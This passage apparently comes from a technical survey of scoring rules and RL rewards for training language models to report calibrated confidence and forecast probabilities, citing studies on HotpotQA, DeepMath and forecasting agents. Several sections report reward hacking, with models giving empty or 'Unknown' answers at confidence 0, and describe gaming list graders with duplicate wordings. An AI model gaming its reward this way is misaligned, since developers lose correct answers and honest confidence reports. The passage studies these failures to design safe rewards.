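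Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider any pair of smooth functions, with f(c) the reward for a right answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call a pair *hackable* if a model can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. They prove that a pair is safe, at least in the weak sense that neither a false confidence nor a worse answer can earn more, if and only if:

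- as c rises, f never falls and g never rises, and their slopes are in the proportion (1 − c) to −c, which makes honest confidence optimal
- at confidences close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one

This condition is in substance the same, since any such pair can be written as a bonus minus a proper loss, but it is easier to check. The gap between f and g never shrinks as confidence rises, so a designer only needs to check confidences near 0. With the doubled squared error, a right answer given with confidence 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. With the log loss, the right answer earns minus infinity.

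It also follows that an infinite penalty for confident errors does not by itself make a pair of scores unsafe. One of the safe pairs that Tan and colleagues test gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A model that is certain and wrong scores minus infinity, as under the log score. But at confidence 0, right and wrong answers both score 0, so a model can't gain by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right scores about 0.05 on average.

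### What happens in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two useful paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. They tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't trained on.

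| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
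| Correctness minus log loss | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 0.21 |

The model trained only on correctness stated a confidence near 100% almost every time. A model that is always certain and right 63% of the time has a calibration error and a Brier loss of 0.37. Adding the squared error removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained with the squared error also did slightly better than a separate model of the same size trained only to judge the first model's answers.

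Most of the fall in the Brier loss comes from removing the overconfidence. A model with 62.1% accuracy that wrote "62%" beside every answer would have a loss of 0.235. The trained model reached 0.21, so its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but only moderately. If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the right one has the higher confidence 69% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% after training on correctness alone. The average probability of the tokens in the answer was slightly better at this, with the right answer scoring higher 72% of the time. But these probabilities were far too high overall, with a calibration error of 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning.

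The results on other datasets are more mixed, and a calibration error of 0.21 is still large. On CommonsenseQA, one of these datasets, every method got about 90% right, so the overconfident model looked well calibrated by luck. The method also helped two other open models. Compared with training on correctness alone, it reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same accuracy with either reward (72.7% against 72.9%), and its calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

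Asking a model to reflect more improves its calibration much less than changing the reward does. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the squared error had a calibration error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip that analysis. They also found that when this model answers a question several times, weighting each vote by its stated confidence gives higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

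The predicted failures occurred in some experiments but not others. When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, and both its accuracy and its Brier loss fell to zero. Applying that reward only to the text where the model discusses and states its confidence prevented the collapse. To test the log version, they built a toy task in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. The model trained with the log loss answered −1 with confidence 0 almost every time, while the one trained with the squared error got 34.4% right. But on HotpotQA, the log version lost only a few points of accuracy (last row of the table) and did not collapse into giving wrong answers with confidence 0.

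Tan and colleagues also found the failure on ordinary datasets. They trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, on their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs and on DeepMath-103K, a set of hard mathematics problems. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
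| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The results fit the theory. Under the doubled squared error, nonsense scores better than a real attempt when the chance of being right is below 50%, and the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones. Under the log loss, the threshold is 65%, and accuracy fell further. On the original HotpotQA, with no paragraphs missing, the model gets about two thirds of the questions right, and the log loss lowered accuracy by only one point. In some cases the models wrote "Unknown" with confidence 0.

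Tan and colleagues point out that a model can learn to give up on some questions while its overall accuracy rises, because it is improving on the rest. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy may not notice. It is safer to compare accuracy at each level of difficulty with that of a model trained on correctness alone.

One way to repair the log version is to divide the log loss by ln 202, or about 5.3, which has the same effect as raising the bonus to 5.3. With this change, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model on every dataset. Also clipping the confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203 removes any incentive to be wrong. However, a safe reward doesn't guarantee good training. Rewarding correct answers with c and wrong ones with c + ln(1 − c) is safe in theory, but the model trained this way got only 33.1% of the easy DeepMath problems right.

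Safe rewards can also penalise slight overconfidence and slight underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues constructed a range of safe rewards, some of which penalise overconfidence less and others more. Squared error penalises both equally. In most of their experiments, the rewards that penalised overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models. A developer who considers overconfidence the greater danger can choose a reward that penalises it more.

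### The single guess as a Brier score

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, arrive at the same reward from the Brier score for many outcomes. They trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 forecasting questions, which other language models wrote from news articles. The model gives its best guess and the probability that the guess is right.

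Chandak and colleagues apply the Brier score to a single guess with stated confidence c by assuming that the model gives every other answer a probability of zero. If the guess is right, the loss is (1 − c)². If it is wrong, the loss is c² for the guess plus 1 for the true answer, which was given zero probability. Subtracting the loss from 1 gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right guess and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. Chandak and colleagues call this the Brier score, but it includes one point for a right answer, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary Brier loss.

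They acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification. A forecaster who gives one candidate for prime minister a 40% chance does not think that the other 60% belongs to nobody. The forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting honest confidence in the most likely answer. But the score does not reflect how the other 60% is divided, including how likely the main rival is, and this matters for many uses. For example, a doctor who hears that a pulmonary embolism has a 45% chance will want to know whether the main alternative is pneumonia or a strained muscle.

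The reward also gives little reason to improve an answer that will probably be wrong. The expected reward for an honest guess is p², which changes little when p is near zero. Replacing a guess that has a 1% chance of being right with one that has a 5% chance raises the expected reward by only 0.0024. Chandak and colleagues found that training on this score alone reduced exploration on hard questions, while training on accuracy alone made calibration worse, so they combined the two. If the combination is a simple sum, the expected reward for an honest guess is p + p², and the same improvement raises it by 0.042. Giving the most likely answer with honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward. They report that the trained model matched much larger proprietary models on questions about events from May to August 2025.

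A developer can learn something about the other answers by sampling the model repeatedly. If it gives different answers in different runs and only one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues averaged the confidence for each distinct answer and added up the averages. After training with the squared error, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, so the model was still giving high confidence to incompatible answers.

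### Scoring a list of the likeliest answers

A short list gives more information than a single answer and is much easier to write than a full distribution. Resin defines a *top-k list* as k answers with a confidence for each, where the confidences add up to at most 1. The list is true if it contains the k most likely answers and gives each one its correct probability.

To score a list, Resin divides the missing probability equally among the outcomes not on it, then applies an ordinary scoring rule to the completed report. For the football match, a list with only "home win, 0.5" becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). He proves that if the rule is strictly proper and treats all outcomes alike, then among lists of a given length, only the true ones have the best expected score. Statisticians call such a score *strictly consistent* for top-k lists.

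The theorem needs one precaution, because a forecaster can sometimes reduce the expected loss by listing the least likely outcome. Suppose four outcomes have chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and the forecaster must list two. An honest list has the first outcome at 0.5 and one of the middle two at 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is split equally between the other outcomes, so the completed report is (0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15), with an expected Brier loss of 0.665. If the forecaster instead lists the first outcome at 0.5 and the last at 0.1, the remaining 0.4 gives each middle outcome 0.2. The completed report then matches the true chances exactly, and the expected loss falls to 0.660.

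Resin therefore calls a list valid only if every listed answer has at least as much confidence as the share each unlisted outcome would receive. If a list is invalid, the evaluator removes the lowest-confidence answers one at a time until it is valid, then scores what is left and adds a small penalty. This reduces the strategic list to its first entry, which has an expected loss of 0.667 before the penalty.

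These scores can also compare lists of different lengths, because adding the next most likely answer to a true list never makes the expected score worse. With the Brier score, a forecaster who knows the chances of the football match expects a loss of 0.667 from an empty list, 0.625 from listing the home win, and 0.620 from listing the home win and the draw. Adding the draw lowers the expected loss only slightly, so forecasters have little incentive to write long lists. A forecaster who lists one outcome with a confidence of 1 has a loss of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, which averages to twice the error rate. The same score can therefore compare full reports, lists and bare guesses.

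The method requires the number of possible outcomes, which nobody knows for an open-ended question. With the log score this is a serious problem. If the true answer isn't on the list, its probability is the missing probability divided by the number of unlisted outcomes, so assuming a million possible answers instead of a thousand adds about 6.9 to the loss. With the Brier score it hardly matters. As the number of possible answers grows, each unlisted answer's share shrinks towards zero, and 1 minus the loss approaches

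the sum over the listed answers of yᵢ − (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if it is right. For a list of one, this is the single-guess reward once more. So the simplification that Chandak and colleagues make is nearly exact for a forecaster who spreads the remaining probability thinly over a great many answers.

### Training a model to write a list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train models to write K different answers after one chain of reasoning, each with its own confidence. The reward is

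Σyᵢ − (1/K) Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)²

which differs from the limiting Brier score only in dividing the squared errors by K. With K = 1 it is the single-answer reward.

Suppose exactly one answer to the question is right, and the listed answers have chances p₁, …, p_K. For each answer, the honest confidence is best, and it leaves an expected squared error of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The answer therefore contributes

pᵢ − pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K = (1 − 1/K)pᵢ + pᵢ²/K

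to the expected reward. This rises with pᵢ, so the best list contains the K most likely answers. For the football match with K = 2, the pair "home win, draw" is worth 0.57, "home win, away win" 0.495 and "draw, away win" 0.315. The argument also works if several answers can be right at once, because the contributions simply add up. Puri and colleagues say that models learn to output the K most likely answers, but they don't prove it.

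Dividing by K weakens the incentive to state confidence accurately. Misstating one confidence by 0.3 lowers the expected reward by 0.09 for a single answer but by only 0.03 in a list of three. The order of the list doesn't affect the reward, so nothing directly encourages the model to put its best answer first.

The experiments use Qwen3-8B, trained on three tasks with K = 3. DDXPlus describes a patient's symptoms and asks for plausible diagnoses, of which there are often several. The modified HotpotQA removes one or both of the useful paragraphs, and each question has one right answer. MBPP consists of short programming tasks with more than one correct solution. The table compares a model trained to give one answer, sampled three times, with a model trained to list three answers.

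| Task | Correct answers per set | Accuracy of top answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% | 1,378 → 510 |
| HotpotQA, paragraphs missing | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% | 1,782 → 622 |
| MBPP | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% | 518 → 251 |

The paper's formula for the first column divides by three, but the column must contain counts because one of its values is 1.38. The DDXPlus counts must also ignore repetitions. In a related comparison, a model trained only on correctness was right half the time, so its three samples averaged 1.5 right answers, but its entry is 0.62.

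On all three tasks the lists contained more correct answers and took less than half as many tokens, since the model reasons once instead of three times. On DDXPlus, however, the first answer in the list was twelve percentage points less accurate than the single-answer model's, so a user who wants only one diagnosis is better served by the single-answer model. On the programming tasks, the first program in the list was right far more often than a single answer.

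One published example shows how a list can score higher than a single answer. The patient has a fever, chest pain and a bloody cough. The trained model lists pulmonary embolism at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The dataset's nine accepted diagnoses include pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. A single answer of "pulmonary embolism" at 0.45 would have earned −0.20, while the list earns about 1.58.

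The three confidences in that example add up to 1, although they needn't, because several diagnoses can be correct. On HotpotQA the same habit made the confidences less accurate. When the useful paragraphs were missing, the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, so calibrated confidences would usually have totalled well under 1, but the model's still totalled about 1. The calibration error of its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model, and its Brier loss was 0.22, compared with 0.16. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior tendency that training failed to overcome. The division by K may have contributed by reducing the penalty for the error. But on DDXPlus, the top answer was as well calibrated in lists as in single answers.

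### Answers that mean the same

All of these rewards depend on judging whether an answer is right, and open-ended answers rarely match the official one exactly. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, so that "Geoffrey Everest Hinton" would count as "Geoffrey Hinton". They used a small grader in training and a larger one for the final tests. The two graders agreed on about 97% of responses, and manual checks found at least 95% of the gradings accurate.

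Exact string matching is easier to run, but it makes the confidence partly a forecast about wording. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a person's identity, and the matching program rejects its version of the name one time in five even when the person is right. The confidence with the best expected reward is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A user who reads "72%" will think the model is less sure of the person than it is.

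With a list, the evaluator also has to compare the answers with one another. If the evaluator adds up the confidences of all entries that match the correct answer but squares each wrong entry separately, a model can gain by listing the same answer under several wordings. For example, a model that gives an answer a 60% chance can list it under two wordings at 0.3 each. If the answer is right, the model scores the same as for one entry at 0.6. If it is wrong, the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 instead of 0.36. Once the model splits the answer this way, it gets the best expected score by exaggerating the total to 0.75. The evaluator can prevent this by merging equivalent entries and adding their confidences before looking at the correct answer.

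Puri and colleagues require the answers in a list to differ, and give no reward if the same string appears twice after normalisation. This rule doesn't catch synonyms. They grade diagnoses by exact match, so a second wording of the same diagnosis usually just wastes a place on the list. A more tolerant grader would mark both wordings correct and award the point twice. For programs, they count two answers as different if their syntax trees differ, which is a weak test. In their example of diverse output, two of the three programs do the same thing, converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate results they store.

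Some answers overlap without being equivalent. "Pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" can both be right, and a model's honest confidences in them may be 0.6 and 0.5. The evaluator can't merge these answers. For questions with one correct answer, Puri and colleagues withhold the format reward if the confidences add up to more than 1, a rule that would penalize honest confidences here. It is better to prevent the overlap by specifying how detailed the answer should be. Chandak and colleagues do this in the questions they generate by stating the accepted form of the answer, such as a person's full name as it appears in the official announcement.

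The evaluator must also decide how to grade "not enough information". If this answer counts as wrong, the model should give it a confidence of 0, and under a safe reward the model does at least as well by guessing with low confidence. If the evaluator accepts the answer as correct whenever the necessary paragraph is missing, the model can earn full marks by giving it with a confidence of 1. Tan and colleagues leave open which convention is better. The choice changes what the confidence means, so two models' scores are comparable only if the evaluator used the same convention for both.

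## How the rules differ on the same forecasts

The table compares the main scoring rules on questions with three or more possible outcomes. (On yes/no questions, every rule is both local and additive.)

| Rule | Proper? | Additive over outcomes? | Local? | Bounded? | What it elicits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear score | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Certainty in the likeliest outcome |
| Modal-guess rule | Yes, not strictly | No | No | Yes | The likeliest outcome |
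| Threshold rule | Yes, not strictly | Only if t is at least 1/2 | No | Yes | The likeliest outcome, if its chance exceeds t |
| Answer with confidence | Yes, not strictly | No | No | Yes | The likeliest outcome and its chance |
| Brier score | Strictly | Yes | No | Yes | The whole distribution |
| Log score | Strictly | Yes | Yes | No | The whole distribution |
| Spherical score | Strictly | No | No | Yes | The whole distribution |

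The "answer with confidence" rule gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. To apply this rule or a threshold rule to a full report, the evaluator uses the most probable outcome as the answer and its probability as the confidence.

### Two pairs of reports

The table shows the scores of four reports on a question with three possible outcomes when outcome 1 occurs. Lower is better for the two losses, and higher is better in the other columns.

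| Report | Modal guess | Brier loss | Log loss | Spherical score | Answer with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 1 | 0.420 | 0.693 | 0.772 | 0.750 |
| B (0.49, 0.255, 0.255) | 1 | 0.390 | 0.713 | 0.805 | 0.740 |
| C (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0 | 0.555 | 0.799 | 0.667 | −0.250 |
| D (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 1 | 0.653 | 1.079 | 0.589 | 0.564 |

The modal-guess rule gives A and B the same score. A has the better log score because it gave slightly more probability to outcome 1. B has the better Brier and spherical scores because it spread the remaining probability evenly, while A put 0.40 on a single outcome that did not happen.

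This disagreement nearly disappears when the evaluator averages over many questions of the same kind. Suppose the true chance of outcome 1 is 0.5. A then has the better expected Brier score if the true chance of outcome 2 is above 0.325, and the better expected log score if it is above 0.330. The two rules give different long-run rankings only when that chance is between these values.

The rules split differently on the second pair. All three strictly proper rules rank C above D, although C's top guess was wrong and D's was right. C gave outcome 1 a probability of 0.45, compared with D's 0.34. The modal-guess rule and the answer-with-confidence score rank D first.

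### Should a wrong top guess cost more?

Someone who expects a good forecaster to name the right outcome may see the ranking of C above D as a fault. One remedy is to add a fixed penalty to the loss whenever the top guess is wrong. With three outcomes, the Brier loss is at most 2/3 when the top guess is right and at least 1/2 when it is wrong. A penalty of 1/6 is therefore enough to stop any report with a wrong top guess from beating one with a right top guess. For the log loss, the penalty needed is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

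The penalty preserves the incentive to be honest because it amounts to adding a multiple of the modal-guess rule, which is proper, to a strictly proper rule, and the sum is strictly proper. However, a wrong top guess is weak evidence of a bad forecast. If the true chances are exactly those in report C, outcome 1 occurs 45% of the time, and each time the penalised rule ranks the correct report below a nearly flat one.

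Over many questions, the correct report still has the lowest average loss, but the penalty can change the order of two reports that are both somewhat wrong. In the football match, the true chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The report (0.40, 0.41, 0.19) is closer to these than (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), and its expected Brier loss is 0.642 against 0.663. With the penalty, the expected losses become 0.759 and 0.747. The second report now has the lower expected loss because it gives the most likely outcome the highest probability, though only by 0.01.

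The penalised rule also jumps when the outcome with the highest reported probability changes, so tiny differences between reports can have large effects on the score. In an example from Foster and Hart, the answers to a series of yes/no questions alternate between no and yes, starting with no, and a forecaster always reports the fraction of yes answers so far (1/2 on the first question). The reports approach 1/2, so the average Brier loss approaches 0.25, the same as for always reporting 1/2. But if a report of exactly 1/2 counts as yes, every modal guess is wrong, so the accuracy is zero and a penalty for wrong guesses would apply every time.

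If people will act only on a forecast's top guess, the accuracy of that guess matters, and an evaluator can report it next to the Brier or log score. If the two are combined into one number, readers can't tell which of them determined the ranking.

### Imperfect forecasters

If one forecaster knows the true chances and reports them, every strictly proper rule gives that forecaster the best expected score. Any other forecaster's expected score is worse by the divergence between the true chances and the reported ones. The Brier score measures this divergence by squared distance, the log score by ratios of probabilities, and the spherical score by the angle between the two probability vectors.

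For the football match, compare the nearly flat report with (0.58, 0.37, 0.05), which gives the away win a quarter of its true chance.

| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss | Expected spherical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.58, 0.37, 0.05) | 0.654 | 1.170 | 0.596 |
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.663 | 1.094 | 0.580 |

These are expected values, so more matches will not resolve the disagreement. Which report is more useful depends on the user. Someone choosing between bets on a home win and a draw would do better with the first report, but someone who used it to price insurance against an away win would charge a quarter of the fair price.

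Waghmare and Ziegel, citing a 2020 paper by Patton, point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. They say this is unsurprising and unavoidable, so the evaluator has to choose a rule that suits the application.

Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who is nearly calibrated by the Brier measure is also nearly calibrated by the corresponding measure for every bounded proper rule. But different rules can still rank two perfectly calibrated forecasters differently. In their example, half of all yes/no questions resolve yes. One forecaster, whom we can call Ruth, says 0.2 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half. The other, Carl, says 0.5 on 60% of the questions and is certain, and right, on the remaining 40%.

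| Measure | Ruth | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Brier loss | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| Log loss | 0.500 | 0.416 |
| Spherical score | 0.8246 | 0.8243 |

Ruth wins on accuracy and, very narrowly, on the spherical score, while Carl wins on the other two measures. The results differ because the measures weight decision thresholds differently. Ruth's forecasts are more useful for decisions with a threshold between 1/3 and 2/3, where Carl's many reports of 0.5 give little help. Carl's are more useful at all other thresholds, where his certainty helps. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The spherical score gives a threshold of 1/2 about 2.8 times the weight of a threshold near 0 or 1, which is just enough to put Ruth ahead.

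### When every proper rule gives the same ranking

Sometimes the choice of rule doesn't matter. Suppose we group the questions so that Carl gave the same report on every question in a group, and so did Ruth. If the outcomes in every group occur as often as Carl's report implies, Carl does at least as well as Ruth under every proper rule. This is because Carl's report equals the observed frequencies within each group, and under a proper rule no other single report, including Ruth's, can have a better average score there.

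Foster and Hart call a method that achieves this *complete calibeating*. Someone who has seen Carl's report then learns nothing more from Ruth's. This happens when a calibrated forecaster splits each of the other's groups into finer ones, as when one correctly says 0.9 or 0.1 where the other always says 0.5.

Carl fails this test in Foster and Hart's ten-question example. He says 0.5 on six questions, and the event never happens on the three where Ruth says 0.2 and always happens on the three where she says 0.8. Anyone who saw both sets of forecasts could have learned to predict all ten answers correctly, which neither forecaster comes close to doing alone. So when two rules rank a pair of forecasters differently, it is worth checking whether combining their forecasts would beat both.

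Yes/no questions allow a more direct check, because every proper rule is a mixture of threshold rules. The evaluator plots each forecaster's average threshold score at every threshold from 0 to 1. If one forecaster scores at least as well as the other at every threshold, that forecaster scores at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, as Ruth's and Carl's do at 1/3 and 2/3, some proper rules give one forecaster the better score and some the other.

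### One model trained with five rewards

The same issue arises with training rewards, since a model with limited training never reaches the perfect report. Turtel and colleagues tested this in August 2026 by training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper rewards. These were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two members of the beta family. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near one half.

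The yes/no questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether André Ventura would win Portugal's presidential runoff in February 2026. For each question, the model received summaries of news published before the forecast date, and it resolved 7 to 90 days later. The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965, of which 28.5% resolved yes.

For each training question, the model wrote eight forecasts, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. All five runs used the same settings except for the reward. In the test, each model answered every question five times, and the table pools all the answers. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen question that resolved yes got a higher probability than a randomly chosen question that resolved no.

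| Reward in training | Brier loss | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

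Always reporting 28.5% would give a Brier loss of 0.204. The untrained model removes about 9% of that, and the Brier-trained model about 19%.

Every reward lowered the Brier loss. The evidence is weakest for Beta(8,8), whose gain is significant at the 5% but not the 1% level. Its poor calibration may reflect its weights. If a forecaster believes 5% and reports 15%, the expected loss rises by 0.01 under the Brier score but by only about 0.00005 under Beta(8,8). If the forecaster believes 45% and reports 55%, the expected loss rises more under Beta(8,8) than under the Brier score. The data contain many unlikely events, and this reward barely penalized errors in their probabilities.

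Of the five rewards, only the log and Brier results suggest that developers should train on the rule they will be judged by. The spherical-trained model came third on the spherical score, and the Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) models came third and last on their own rules. The best model under each rule also depends on how the evaluator handles repeated answers. The next table shows which reward produced the best model under each rule.

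| Rule used in the test | One answer | Median of five answers | All five answers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Beta(2,8) | Brier | Brier |
| Log | Beta(2,8) | Brier | Log |
| Spherical | Spherical | Brier | Brier |
| Beta(2,8) | Beta(2,8) | Brier | Log |
| Beta(8,8) | Spherical | Brier | Brier |

Most of these margins are tiny. The Brier-trained model beat the log-trained one by 0.0005 in pooled Brier loss, while the 95% confidence interval for each model's gain over the untrained one is about 0.02 wide.

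The main comparison also uses only one training run per reward, so chance differences between runs could account for the gaps. Turtel and colleagues checked this by training three models with the log reward and three with the Brier reward.

| Average of three runs | Brier loss | Log score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log reward | 0.1651 | −0.5126 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
| Brier reward | 0.1662 | −0.5242 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |

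The log-trained models now have the better average Brier loss too, and the Brier-trained models no longer have the advantage in AUC. The difference in Brier loss is still smaller than the variation among runs with the same reward. With the Brier reward, for example, losses ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682. The log score separates the two groups better, since the worst log-trained model scored slightly higher than the best Brier-trained one.

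Turtel and colleagues put more emphasis on how the errors differ. They use a statistical model to divide each reward's gain over the untrained model into less systematic bias, more information about the outcome, and less random noise. In the main runs, these parts are an estimated 6.1%, 1.3% and 2.6% of the untrained model's Brier loss for the log reward, and 5.8%, 3.7% and 0.4% for the Brier reward. The Brier reward's advantage in information and the log reward's advantage in noise both reappeared in the three-run check.

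If these estimates are right, the log-trained model is better when someone uses a single answer, and averaging should help the Brier-trained model more, because averaging removes noise. The results fit these predictions only loosely. Taking the median of five answers lowered the Brier loss by 0.0038 for the Brier-trained model and 0.0026 for the log-trained one, but the log-trained model had a slightly higher Brier loss on single answers.

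The five runs did not all use the same amount of computation, because the models trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as many tokens as those trained with the spherical score. Turtel and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the rewards instead of tuning it for each, so a reward that did badly here might do better with other settings.

Three of the five co-authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions, so the company has a commercial interest in showing that training on such questions improves forecasts. That is a reason to want independent confirmation of the gain over the untrained model, but the company has no obvious motive to favour one scoring rule over another.

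### An agent that finds its own evidence

In their experiment, Turtel and colleagues gave the model its evidence. In *ALPHABET* (October 2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to search for evidence as well as forecast. Their system, AlphaBet, uses the open model GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive, read articles, run calculations and then give a probability for every listed outcome. It forecasts each event on several dates, using only articles published by that date, and receives the negative Brier loss as its reward each time.

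The training data were 1,028 events from Polymarket, with 3,965 combinations of event and date. The tests used later events from March to May 2026. Many of these events have several outcomes, and the Brier loss sums over all of them, so its values are not comparable with those for yes/no questions.

| Model | Brier loss, Forecast-Dojo | Accuracy, Forecast-Dojo | Brier loss, FutureX | Accuracy, FutureX |
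|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 22.9% | 0.680 | 30.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 41.6% | 0.612 | 51.3% |
| OpenForecaster training | 0.765 | 42.8% | 0.583 | 52.6% |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 0.668 | 47.2% | 0.540 | 53.2% |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 0.626 | 50.5% | 0.528 | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 50.0% | 0.497 | 58.9% |

AlphaBet improved on both benchmarks by both measures, but its average log score on Forecast-Dojo was still 0.40 below the prediction market's. On a typical question there, the market's probability for the actual outcome was about one and a half times AlphaBet's.

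The rules give conflicting results in the row for OpenForecaster, Chandak and colleagues' method for training a model to give one answer with a confidence. On Forecast-Dojo, the method slightly raised accuracy but also raised the Brier loss, almost to that of a report with equal probabilities. This may be partly because the evaluators converted each answer to a full report by dividing the remaining probability equally among the other outcomes.

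A better score could come from better evidence or from better use of it. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles each agent found and gave them to models that could not search. With the same articles, the trained model's Brier loss was about 0.06 lower than the untrained model's. The articles AlphaBet found lowered the loss of every model given them, including two from other companies, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from better conversion of evidence into probabilities.

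Ye and colleagues' most useful result for choosing a reward concerns GRPO's division of rewards by the group's standard deviation, which He and colleagues blamed for weakening threshold penalties. AlphaBet and the five-reward experiment both leave out this division, but Ye and colleagues also trained versions with it. The table gives the results on all 3,188 test forecasts, with invalid answers given the worst possible score.

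| Reward | Division | Brier loss | Log score | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Invalid answers account for part of the difference under the Brier reward, but not under the log reward, where both versions gave similar numbers of them. When Ye and colleagues compared only questions on which both versions gave valid forecasts, the division still made the Brier and log scores significantly worse, but accuracy did not differ significantly. The models trained with the division were too confident, which an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

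A yes/no question shows why this happens. Suppose the true chance of yes is 0.8 and the group's forecasts are all close to 0.8. Under the Brier score, a forecast slightly above the group's average gains a little if the answer is yes and loses four times as much if it is no. Yes is four times as likely, so the gains and losses balance and the forecasts stay put. But because all the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size. The higher forecast now gains 80% of the time and loses the same amount 20% of the time, so training pushes the reports towards 1, as the linear score does.

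The four-to-one ratio is the same for every smooth, strictly proper rule, so with closely spaced forecasts the division would remove almost all the differences among the five rewards. Ye and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, the division leaves the incentive intact in large groups only if the scores vary equally under every outcome. Otherwise it may make the reports too confident, too flat or wrong in some other way.

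The two experiments gave opposite results on which reward is better. Without the division, the Brier-trained agent beat the log-trained one on both the Brier and log scores, but in the three-run check by Turtel and colleagues, the log-trained models averaged better on both. The agents' results come from one run per reward, and the log-trained agent's ten extra invalid answers explain more than half of its deficit in log score. The settings were not tuned separately for each reward in either experiment, so it remains unclear whether the Brier or log score is better for training.
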